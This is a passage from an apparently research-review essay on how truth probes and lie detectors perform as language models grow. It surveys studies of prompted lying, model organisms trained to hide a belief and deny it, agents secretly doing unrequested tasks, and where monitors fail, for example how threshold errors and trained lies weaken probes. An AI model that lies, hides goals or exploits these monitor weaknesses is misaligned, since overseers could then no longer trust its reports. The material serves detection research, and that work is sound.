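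The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M one but is twice as wide, so greater depth can't explain the jump. Accuracy changed little as the models grew almost sevenfold beyond 1B. This pattern resembles the minimum width in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model more than a steady benefit from extra width. Whether truth follows the same pattern in Pythia is an open question.

Wu and Wei come closer to separating the effect of size from that of knowledge in another of their datasets. In each conversation, a user makes a factual claim and the assistant agrees, and the probe must detect whether the claim is false. They included only facts that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B had judged correctly. Probe error still fell with size in all five families, which suggests that larger models do more than learn additional facts. But only about one in eight pairs of statements passed this filter, and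 the small model could have judged many of them correctly by luck. The models also didn't all train on the same text.

Wu and Wei studied the effect of more training text at a fixed model size by probing checkpoints of two OLMo 3 models. The error for the 7B model fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the released version. For the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 to 0.103 and then 0.072. As in Pythia 6.9B, the truth signal kept improving without an increase in size, which is hard to explain by capacity alone. The later stages use less text, selected more carefully, so the quality of the text may matter as well as its quantity.

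The 32B model's error at the end of the first stage was close to that of the finished 7B model, so extra parameters and further training seem partly interchangeable. Wu and Wei leave open how to combine the two in a single law. Such a law would also need to cover transfer to new topics and sentence forms to test the explanations, because lower error on simple facts could come from greater knowledge alone.

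## Where the trend levels off or reverses

Truth probes don't improve with every increase in model size. A score can level off because the test is too easy to register further improvement (a measurement ceiling). If it levels off well below the maximum, that suggests a real plateau in how models encode truth. Some scores also fall. In the best-studied case, the plateau is at least partly a measurement ceiling, and the decline is in the model's written output, not its activations.

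### A logic test at three sizes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3 models could tell if a conclusion follows from a list of premises. The test used 600 arguments, made by writing out 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas each. For each argument, the model answered YES or NO to the real conclusion in one trial and to a false one in another. Each false conclusion made a single change to the meaning of the real one, reversing the polarity in 527 cases and swapping names or parts of the sentence in the rest. The test concerns validity given the premises, which is close to factual truth but not the same thing.

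The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 structures at a time and tested it on the remaining one. They also recorded the output margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. The margin's AUROC measures how well it ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones, regardless of where the model switches from NO to YES.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
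| Output margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Gap (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy when free to write anything | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The smallest model answered YES every time, but a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly. Making the model 13 times larger appears to add little to what the probe can detect.

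### How a flat score can hide growing separation

AUROC compresses differences near the top of its range. Suppose the scores of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, with averages *D* standard deviations apart. The difference between a random true score and a random false one also follows a bell curve, with an average of *D* and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

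AUROC = Φ(D / √2), so D = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Separation (standard deviations) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.998 |

Increasing the separation from 1 to 2 standard deviations adds 0.16 to the AUROC, but increasing it from 3 to 4 adds only about 0.015. The rise in AUROC from 0.964 to 0.989 corresponds to an increase in separation from about 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations, or 27%. The same gain of 0.025 starting from chance would take an increase of less than 0.1 standard deviations.

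The probe's accuracy provides a check on D, the estimated separation between the two averages. With a threshold halfway between them, accuracy should be Φ(D / 2), which gives 89.8% at 0.6B and 94.7% at 4B. The observed accuracies were 89.8% and 95.0%, so the probe's error rate halved while its AUROC barely changed. Villuri and colleagues also measured the separation directly and found a larger increase, from 2.28 to 3.74. The calculation is only approximate because real scores don't follow exact bell curves.

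Some of this growth may come from where the probe read each model rather than from model size. It read the smallest model at the answer token and the other two at the last token of the prompt, and those positions may differ in how clearly they encode the verdict.

### Whether the improvement stops at 4B

The probe's AUROC is the same at 4B and 8B, so converting it to a separation can't reveal any hidden growth. But an error of half a percentage point in either direction in AUROC could hide a sizeable improvement, since an AUROC of 0.984 corresponds to a separation of 3.0 and one of 0.994 to 3.6.

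A few wrong labels could also limit the score. If 13 of the 600 false conclusions did follow from their premises, a perfect probe would score 0.989. A probe on Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5 mini scored 0.990 on the same trials, and we would expect such similar scores if the test itself limited them. But Villuri and colleagues had the false conclusions independently checked, so wrong labels may not be the explanation.

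The mix of questions is a more likely reason. At 0.6B, the probe already scored 0.985 on false conclusions with reversed polarity, which make up most of the test. It scored 0.864 when parts of the sentence were swapped and about 0.8 or less when names were swapped. A larger model could improve a lot on these harder cases while barely changing the overall score.

A probe can also score well on this test without the premises. On the 0.6B model, a probe scored 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 when the researchers removed them. Plausibility alone therefore accounts for much of the score, particularly for negations. But when the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, removing the premises lowered the score from 0.915 to 0.592.

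In a second task, the model read a series of moves on a grid and judged a statement about the final position. True and false statements gave equally plausible coordinates, which removed the plausibility cue. On short paths, the 0.6B model's output margin had an AUROC of 0.587, and the probe scored 0.704. The output margin of Qwen3 1.7B reached 0.799 on the grid task, so the larger model still brought a large improvement, at least in the output.

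Ying and colleagues' probes scored 0.74 on sycophancy for both the 8B and the 70B Llama before chat training, which is too low for a measurement ceiling to explain the flat results. This is better evidence for a real plateau, although it concerns transfer to one kind of lying. Ravulapalli and Chadha's Pythia probes also levelled off well below a perfect score, but they tested memory for the prompt rather than truth, so they are only an analogy.

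A measure with no upper limit avoids the ceiling. Armstrong and colleagues divided the length of the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers by the typical spread of a single entry in that difference. This signal-to-noise ratio rose from 8.1 in Llama 3.2 1B to 11.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 8.4 to 14.9 between the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. However, if every entry has the same average shift and spread, the ratio grows with the square root of the activation's width, even though each entry is no more informative. The 8B Llama is twice as wide as the 1B one, so width alone would raise the ratio from 8.1 to about 11.5, slightly above the observed value. For Qwen, width would explain a rise to 12.8. Accuracy on school science questions is better evidence of improvement. It rose from 45% to 59% in Llama and from 61% to 80% in Qwen.

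### The gap between probe and output

The probe's AUROC advantage over the output margin shrank by nearly 90%, from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B. AUROC exaggerates this change too. Converted to separation, the advantage fell by about 60%, from about 0.8 standard deviations to 0.3. When separation was measured directly, the fall was larger. The probe led by 2.28 to 1.72 at 0.6B, but both measured 3.74 at 4B.

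The smallest model always answered YES, but its output still carried information about the verdict. The output margin ranked conclusions fairly well but was shifted towards YES, on average 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer switches. Subtracting one constant from the margin, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Instruction tuning didn't create the bias towards YES, because the 0.6B model already had it before tuning. The bias was nearly absent from the untuned 4B model.

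A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers even if everything it finds is also in the model's output, as a simple example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Suppose a model always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is right and −2 when B is wrong. The model always answers A because A scores higher, but anyone who can see B's score knows the right answer. In their test on the errors of the 1.4B Pythia model, a classifier using the model's final activation did no better than one using the model's scores for the candidate answers.

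Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion about predicting models' errors. Controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe signal across 14 models. The amount that remained depended on the model's architecture and training.

A probe also adds less when the output alone already allows accurate predictions. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor that already used information from the output. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, this raised AUROC by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model, compared with 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. On the database task, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, so activations could add very little, however well they encoded the answer.

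Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that their direction's lead over the baseline grew with model size. On school science questions, the direction beat choosing the most probable answer by 20 percentage points in Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 32 in the 7B version. In Llama, the lead grew from 10 points at 1B to 13 at 8B. The choice of baseline may explain the conflict. The probability of an answer's text depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it is right, while a YES/NO margin comes from asking about correctness directly. The lead over answer probability, the weaker baseline, could grow with size even if the lead over the YES/NO margin shrinks.

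*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that linear models using activations often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the text output did, in language models from 1B to 70B parameters. This doesn't conflict with the shrinking gap in Qwen3, because the paper compared the linear models with the written answer, not with the scores behind it. Estimating a quantity is also a different task from judging truth.

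Even at 4B, the probe captured a little information that the model's answers did not. On the 82 questions the 4B model got wrong, a probe trained on other structures gave the right verdict 63% of the time. The Qwen3 results therefore suggest that a probe adds less as models grow, but they cover only one family, no model above 8B, and no questions that gave the model an incentive to misreport its verdict.

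### When the larger model answers worse

Free-form accuracy fell from 93.2% for the 4B model to 84.8% for the 8B model, mostly because 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO and were counted as errors. The 8B model got 93.7% of the rest right, and it did better than the 4B model when limited to answering YES or NO.

A larger reversal appeared when Villuri and colleagues told models to answer with arbitrary letters, B if the conclusion was supported and A if it wasn't. In one version of this prompt, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03. To score that low, the model must separate valid from invalid conclusions very well but assign them the wrong letters. Neither result shows that the larger model encodes the verdict less clearly.

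A probe's score can fall without the encoding getting worse. Garg showed this with small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate, a problem where researchers can calculate the best score any probe could achieve. After a change in the data, the share of variation in the target that the probe explained fell from 64% to 40%, but the best possible share also fell, from 82% to 47%. The probe captured 78% of the possible improvement over a prediction from simple inputs before the change, and 82% after it. Nobody can calculate this limit for ordinary truth datasets, so a drop on a harder dataset is difficult to interpret.

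### The anomaly in Llama 2 70B

The clearest unexplained reversal in a truth probe occurs in the 70B Llama 2, where Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe has poor average accuracy when trained on statements about cities and their negations.

The same probe classified 99% of negated Spanish translations correctly at 70B, slightly more than at 13B, so trouble with the word "not" can't be the main cause of the losses. Adding the probe's direction to false Spanish statements had 81% of the full effect at 70B, close to the 85% at 13B, so the direction is still relevant to truth. The losses must therefore come from other test sets.

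Probe accuracy could level off or fall in larger models because the probe's threshold is badly placed, or because a large feature unrelated to truth interferes with the probe. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy for each test set would distinguish a bad threshold from a failure to score true statements above false ones.

Another possible explanation is where the probe reads. The 70B model seemed to summarise statements about cities at the full stop, but not statements about Spanish words, so a probe that always reads the full stop might miss information about truth stored elsewhere. However, a mass-mean probe trained on number comparisons classified 97% of the Spanish statements correctly at the full stop, the same as at 13B.

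These findings are compatible because patching tests whether the model's answer depends on an activation, while probing tests whether the activation contains the information. The 70B model seems to encode the truth of Spanish statements at the full stop without relying on that activation when it answers. Using a fixed token position is therefore more likely to weaken interventions in the largest model than to prevent a probe from detecting truth, though other kinds of statement could behave differently.

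### How the choice of layer can create a reversal

The layer matters at least as much as the position. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the general truth direction accounted for about 10% of the truth-related variation and the polarity-sensitive direction for about 38%. By the middle layers, the general direction had the larger share. They describe layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, as part of this transition. The transition may come at different depths in different models, so comparing two model sizes at the same layer can make either one look less abstract than it is.

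Vicidomini's results show that reading a model at too late a layer can cause the same problem. At each model's best layer, the single truth axis scored 0.682 in Granite 3B and 0.662 in Granite 1B. Three layers later, the smaller model was ahead, 0.607 to 0.570. In Llama 3.2, the 3B model led the 1B model by 0.094 at the best layer and by 0.189 three layers later. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.022, so chance could produce differences as large as those in Granite, but probably not those in Llama.

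The truth signal fades after its peak partly because the MLP (feed-forward layer) tends to write in the opposite direction along the axis, while attention tends to preserve the difference between true and false statements. Vicidomini tested this by switching off each part in the three layers after the peak, then fitting a new axis.

| Model | Both parts on | MLP off | Attention off |
|---|---|---|---|
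| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.712 | 0.815 | 0.708 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.793 | 0.846 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.551 | 0.744 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.740 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.574 | 0.785 | 0.536 |
| Granite 1B | 0.607 | 0.682 | 0.562 |
| Granite 3B | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

Switching off the MLP helped in every model. In the first four rows, switching off attention clearly hurt only the two 3B models, so the conflict seemed to be a feature of larger models. The pattern did not hold when Vicidomini extended the comparison to ten models. TinyLlama and Granite 1B lost more without attention than the smaller Qwen and Llama models had, and Granite 3B lost nothing. Vicidomini concludes that 250 pairs of statements are too few to settle the question. All the models have fewer than 4 billion parameters, so the conflict could still change with size in larger ones.

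### Training recipe against size

A newer training recipe can make up for a smaller model. In Bao and colleagues' negation test, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B each passed on four of six topics. The older model's five billion extra parameters gave it no visible advantage, though a tie on such a coarse measure doesn't show that the newer model encodes truth better.

In other comparisons, the smaller model scored higher. On the logic test, the output margin of SmolLM2 1.7B never exceeded an AUROC of 0.82 across several prompt wordings, while that of Qwen3 0.6B reached 0.887 with the main prompt. On CounterFact, Vicidomini's full probe scored 0.759 on Phi-2 (2.7B parameters) and 0.831 on TinyLlama (1.1B). Phi-2 runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, which may have contributed to its lower score.

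Differences in training can also change the trend within one model family. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models partly by distillation. If this raised the smallest models' scores the most, the curve is flatter than it would be if every size had been trained the same way on the same text. The near-level scores from 0.6B to 8B could therefore partly reflect how well Alibaba trained the small models, and they don't show that extra parameters stop helping beyond a certain size.

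## Lie detection by model size

The probes described so far mostly classify statements that a model reads, but lie detection requires classifying statements that the model itself writes. In experiments that instruct or pressure models to lie, probes usually do better on larger models and often fail on the smallest. This improvement is harder to interpret because better training can raise a probe's score as much as extra size does, and larger models also more reliably follow instructions to lie.

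### Reading a falsehood and telling one

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as stating something one believes to be false and intending the listener to accept it. A model that has learned the wrong capital of Australia and repeats it is therefore inaccurate but honest. Researchers who build lie detectors often drop the condition about intention because a model's intentions are hard to establish.

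Using a truth probe to detect lies, by flagging sentences that a model writes but represents as false, is difficult because the model's activations while it lies also reflect the instruction to lie and the answer it is about to give. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether statements were true, telling them either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they calculated the average difference in activations between true and false statements under each instruction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two differences pointed in roughly the same direction where true and false statements first became separable, diverged in the middle layers, and pointed in nearly opposite directions in the later layers.

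The two-direction model of negation suggests a simple way this could happen. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let s be +1 when the prompt asks for honesty and −1 when it asks for lies. The model answers "true" when ts is +1, so we can write its activation as

a = μ + tT + tsA + sL

Here T is the truth direction, A encodes the upcoming answer and L encodes the instruction. True and false statements separate along T + A when the model is honest and along T − A when it lies. By the same calculation as for negation, if T and A are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is 1 before the model has formed an answer, 0 when T and A are equally long, and −0.8 when A is three times as long as T. The measured direction could therefore reverse without any change in T, because the answer becomes more prominent in later layers. Yang and colleagues found the same reversal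 when a model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint, so the reversal isn't specific to lying.

With equal numbers of true and false statements, the other terms cancel, and the average difference between the honest and lying conditions is 2L. A lie detector trained on this contrast therefore learns L, which need not be similar to the T that a truth probe learns.

L may also encode something other than lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested directions made by contrasting deceptive personas with honest ones. When the deceptive personas denied knowing things they knew, the resulting direction flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", including the honest ones. A direction trained on identically worded denials separated lies from honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third.

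### Arguing for wrong answers

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, compared lie detection across sizes of Qwen2.5. They had each model write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU subjects such as nutrition and philosophy. They then trained logistic regression probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart, using the activation at the end of each one.

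Probes on the 1.5B model did no better than guessing, while probes on the best layers of the 7B and 14B models reached 70% to 80% accuracy. The study also included 1.5B and 7B versions that DeepSeek had trained for step-by-step reasoning. Probes on the 7B reasoning model exceeded 90% accuracy, so in this comparison reasoning training helped more than doubling the model's size.

Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions related to deception. Like Ying and colleagues, they repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction, w, from every activation:

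h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

The rounds stopped when a new probe did no better than guessing. This took about 20 rounds for Qwen2.5 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen2.5 14B and the 7B reasoning model.

A single difference between honest and deceptive activations can produce more than one "deception direction", so these counts don't mean that the larger models have 100 separate representations of deception. Suppose two honest arguments have activations (3, 1) and (1, −1), and two deceptive ones have (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The averages of the two groups differ only in the first entry. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), and removing it leaves only the position along (1, 1). The honest arguments then score 4 and 0 and the deceptive ones 0 and −4, so a second probe still works fairly well and yields a second direction from the same difference. Larger models also have longer activations, which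 gives the procedure more directions to find.

In this task, the model argues for a wrong answer on request, which is quite different from lying. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not be deceiving anyone in a meaningful sense.

### Prompted lying in 31 models

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 31 open-weight models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters on trivia questions. Each model saw each question twice, once with a system prompt encouraging honesty and once with one encouraging lies, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which should prevent a small model's ignorance from lowering the detector's score.

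They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe is a classifier trained on activations from factual statements, under prompts for honesty or deception. It averages its score over the words of the reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to the follow-up question "did you lie in the last message?"
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions after the reply and uses only the probabilities the model gives to each answer.
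- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reply and any written reasoning but not the system prompt.

Capability was measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general benchmark score that ranged from 9 to 54 for these models. Detection was measured by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly identified, so guessing gives 50%.

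All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. A rank correlation is 1 if ordering the models by capability also orders them by detection accuracy, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table gives more detail, using the scores Cooney and colleagues report for each model. The last two columns come from fitting a straight line to those scores.

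| Detector | Rank correlation | Gain per 10 index points | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.71 | 4.7 points | 10 points |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.54 | 2.7 points | 7 points |
| Apollo probe | 0.52 | 2.8 points | 6 points |
| Unrelated questions | 0.41 | 1.7 points | 5 points |

The judge's steep slope comes largely from Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Gemma 3, which don't write out their reasoning before answering. The judge scored only 53% to 60% on these three models, and without them its slope falls from 4.7 to 1.4 points. The slope therefore has little to do with how models encode lies. Cooney and colleagues fitted curves, which follow the judge's scores better than straight lines do, and found the most scatter for the Did-You-Lie probe.

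The two activation probes are about 13 percentage points more accurate on the most capable model than on the least capable. Changing a probe's training data can have an equally large effect. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied examples of deception, its accuracy fell from 95% to 82% on Qwen3.5 27B but rose from 84% to 92% on Qwen3.6 27B. Capability is therefore a weak predictor of how well a given probe will work on a particular model.

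Parameter count is an even less reliable guide, as the scores within model families show.

| Model | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 69% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 86% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 79% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91% | 77% |
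| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 68% |

In Gemma 4, the Apollo probe improves with every increase in size, while the Did-You-Lie probe gets worse from 4B upwards. Clearer encoding of lying in larger Gemma models should improve both probes, so it alone doesn't explain these results. In Qwen3, both probes score lower at 32B than at 14B. The largest difference at a fixed size is between generations. The Apollo probe scores 25 points higher on Qwen3.5 4B than on Qwen3 4B.

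Some of the scatter probably comes from the thresholds. Cooney and colleagues set each one so that the detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests, which may not be a suitable threshold for trivia.

They also found that a threshold error had inflated a well-known earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the level that 1% of these averages exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the level that 1% of the individual token scores exceeded.

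This can make the threshold far too low. Suppose 98 honest replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two honest replies have 10 tokens each, all scoring 5. The two short replies contain only 0.2% of the tokens, so the pooled method could set the threshold just above 0 and flag 2% of the replies instead of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. This 23-point drop is larger than the gain either activation probe shows across the whole capability range.

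All of these results concern prompted lying, and the activation probes did much worse on lies that models had learned to tell through training.

### Using a lie detector during training

A company could also use a lie detector to decide which training examples need careful review. In preference training, a model learns from judgments about which of two replies is better. Reviewers who can't spot a plausible lie may reward it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) proposed sending replies flagged by a detector to expensive, reliable reviewers and leaving the rest to cheap ones.

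*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) tested this method on Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. Each example had a prompt containing a sensitive fact, a user's question, and two pre-written replies, one truthful and one deceptive. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer. Simulated reviewers preferred the deceptive reply about 73% of the time if the detector missed it and 12% of the time if the detector flagged it. A reward model learned these preferences, and the language model was then trained to earn high rewards without diverging too far from its original version.

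When the detector was set to catch 99% of deceptive replies during labelling, 34% of the final 1B model's replies were both deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% for the 405B model. The decline with model size is robust in both families for detectors set to catch at least 80% of deceptive replies. In Llama, it doesn't depend on the 405B model, which was trained only once. In Qwen, the trend is noisier, and it isn't statistically significant for detectors set to catch 70% or less.

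Better detection explains little of this fall, because the detector's AUROC was above 0.98 at every size. Undetected deception also depends on how often the model deceives, and larger models deceived less often even before this training. The larger models' reward models, however, tended to favour undetected lies more strongly when the detector missed many of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the larger models' greater initial honesty made up for this. The figures of 34% and 14% therefore mostly measure how models behave under this kind of oversight, not how clearly they represent lying.

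The detector was much less practical when its training data came from elsewhere. Hollinsworth and colleagues set it to catch 90% of deceptive replies and measured how many honest ones it also flagged. The figures below are for Llama 70B and Qwen 32B.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of conversation | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure | 3.7% | 43–67% |
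| Simple true and false statements | 14% | – |

The last row is for a detector trained on simple factual statements from Marks and Tegmark and tested on lies in conversation. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average scores for lies and honest responses are about 2.4 standard deviations apart for this detector and 4.0 for the one trained on matching conversations. A direction learned from simple facts therefore carries information about lies in Llama 70B, but it misses much of what the detector trained on conversations can use.

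Larger models did not prevent errors when a detector was trained on one kind of text and tested on another. At the highest detection rates, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the 8B Llama's own truthful replies. Detectors trained on a model's own text and tested on other text raised far more false alarms at 70B than at 8B.

### Nine recent models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) tested newer models and more powerful probes. It trained four kinds of probe on FIBS, a dataset of about 163,000 conversations labelled by whether the last reply knowingly contradicts something established earlier. The nine models were five sizes of Qwen3.5 (2B to 397B), three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30B to 550B), and Kimi K3.

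The main test was to detect when an AI agent was secretly working on a task its user had not requested. On the largest models, the best probes generally matched or beat monitors that read only the agent's visible actions. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. The smallest Nemotron has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so the number of active parameters may matter more than the total.

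On most of the larger models, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, however, an average of linear probes from six layers scored 0.89, while two probes that combine information from many tokens and layers scored 0.98. Those two probes also did consistently better than the linear probes on a test where a hint led models to change an answer they had given in all ten trials without it. The linear probes read only the end of the conversation, so the gap could arise because they miss information earlier in the conversation or because some of the information is not encoded linearly. Either way, simple linear probes may miss part of what a very large model encodes.

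In another test, the probes had to identify false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions. All four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5 2B. Separately, the larger Qwen models gave fewer false answers.

### Clearer encoding, better comprehension or more reliable lying

Lie detection could improve with size even if larger models don't encode lying more clearly. One reason is that small models often fail to lie when asked. Boxo and colleagues classified only 66.5% of Qwen2.5 1.5B's responses as deceptive, and 79.2% of the 14B model's. Suppose half of a test set is labeled "deceptive", those labels are right at these rates, and all the other labels are right. A perfect detector would then agree with (1 + 0.665) / 2 = 83% of the labels at 1.5B and 90% at 14B.

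Unreliable lying would therefore lower the best possible score by about 6 points, but the gap between the probes was closer to 30. Filtering out bad arguments, as Boxo and colleagues did, should reduce the effect. Wrong labels also make it harder to train a probe, so the total effect could be larger than 6 points. Even so, it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Missing knowledge is a more serious problem for that study than for the comparisons on simple facts, because small models have learned fewer of the answers on MMLU. Cooney and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing each model on facts it had learned, and detection still improved with capability. In the hint test in *Telling FIBS*, every model had given a consistent answer beforehand, yet detection was weakest on the two models with the fewest active parameters.

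Comprehension probably accounts for more of the trend. Many of these methods ask the model a follow-up question and read its activations as it answers. In *Telling FIBS*, changing the wording of this question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5 2B, but by at most 0.06 on the versions from 9B up. If the smallest model encoded deception clearly and understood all the questions, the wording should matter much less. The unrelated-questions classifier also improves with capability, and it uses answer probabilities instead of activations, so part of the trend appears in the models' outputs too. When Cooney and colleagues replaced these probabilities with activations, the classifier's median accuracy fell from 81% to 76%.

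The Apollo probe improved about as much as the Did-You-Lie probe, even though it needs no follow-up question. So understanding the follow-up can't fully explain the improvement, although a model still has to understand the prompt that tells it to lie.

Pre-written replies give the best evidence that the encoding itself becomes clearer with size, because every model processes the same lies and differences in lying ability can't affect the result. In the preference-training study, the detector's AUROC on these replies tended to rise with model size, especially in Llama, and its false positives tended to fall. But every AUROC was above 0.98, which leaves little room to measure improvement. The improvement could also come from better comprehension. A model can represent one of these replies as deceptive only if it detects that the reply conceals a fact given earlier in the prompt, and larger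 models may do this more often.

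## What the trends predict for frontier and superhuman models

Truth probes tend to work better on more capable models, so they might work best on the models that people most need to check. This optimistic extrapolation rests on five premises:

1. As models become more capable, probes separate the true statements they read from the false ones more cleanly and across more topics.
2. The same improvement appears when a prompt makes the models lie.
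3. It extends to lies that models learn through training.
4. It extends to questions whose answers people can't check.
5. The most capable models do nothing that defeats the probes.

If all five hold, probes should be more reliable on a superhuman model than on any model that exists today.

The first two premises have reasonable support, but only as tendencies. Probes did worse on negated city statements in Llama 2 70B than in Llama 2 13B. Among the 31 models that Cooney and colleagues tested, capability only loosely predicted how well activation probes detected lies that the models were prompted to tell. So probes could still work badly on a more capable model. The other three premises concern conditions that most experiments on truth probes don't include.

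### Lies that training produces

A detector trained on prompted lies may partly detect the instruction to lie. A model that learned to lie in training lies without that instruction, so the detector could lose much of its signal. These lies are also the most worrying, because a model with a hidden goal would conceal it without anyone asking it to.

To study such lies, researchers use model organisms, which are models they train to have a known hidden behaviour. It is hard to show that a model organism believes the opposite of what it states. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Many derive from Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. When asked about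 four hidden behaviours it was never trained to have, it wrongly admitted to each 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two newer Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did so at most 2.5% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms from Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. For each, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's responses under that prompt, and had another model edit them lightly. They then trained the model to respond the same way without the prompt. One organism assumes that every user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, and its written reasoning gives the user's gender as the explanation. If asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

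The researchers kept only the lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. The gender organisms acted on it in 60% of these cases with Qwen3.5 and 78% with Qwen3.6.

The table gives median scores for the three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
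|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe fails partly because its threshold is badly placed. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe has the same AUROC and comes close to that accuracy. But a better threshold wouldn't be enough to fix the Apollo probe, because the distance between its average scores for lies and honest replies fell by half, from about 1.9 standard deviations to 0.95.

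The drop can also occur without training. Cooney and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender behaviours, with no extra training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had balanced accuracies near chance, so they seem to miss this style of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained organisms probably comes from the training.

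A judge model that reads the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the lies, so the test contains no lies that the reasoning conceals. Because all 13 organisms have 27 billion parameters, the results show that trained lies are harder to detect at that size, but not whether detection improves as models grow.

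### Better results on the same organisms

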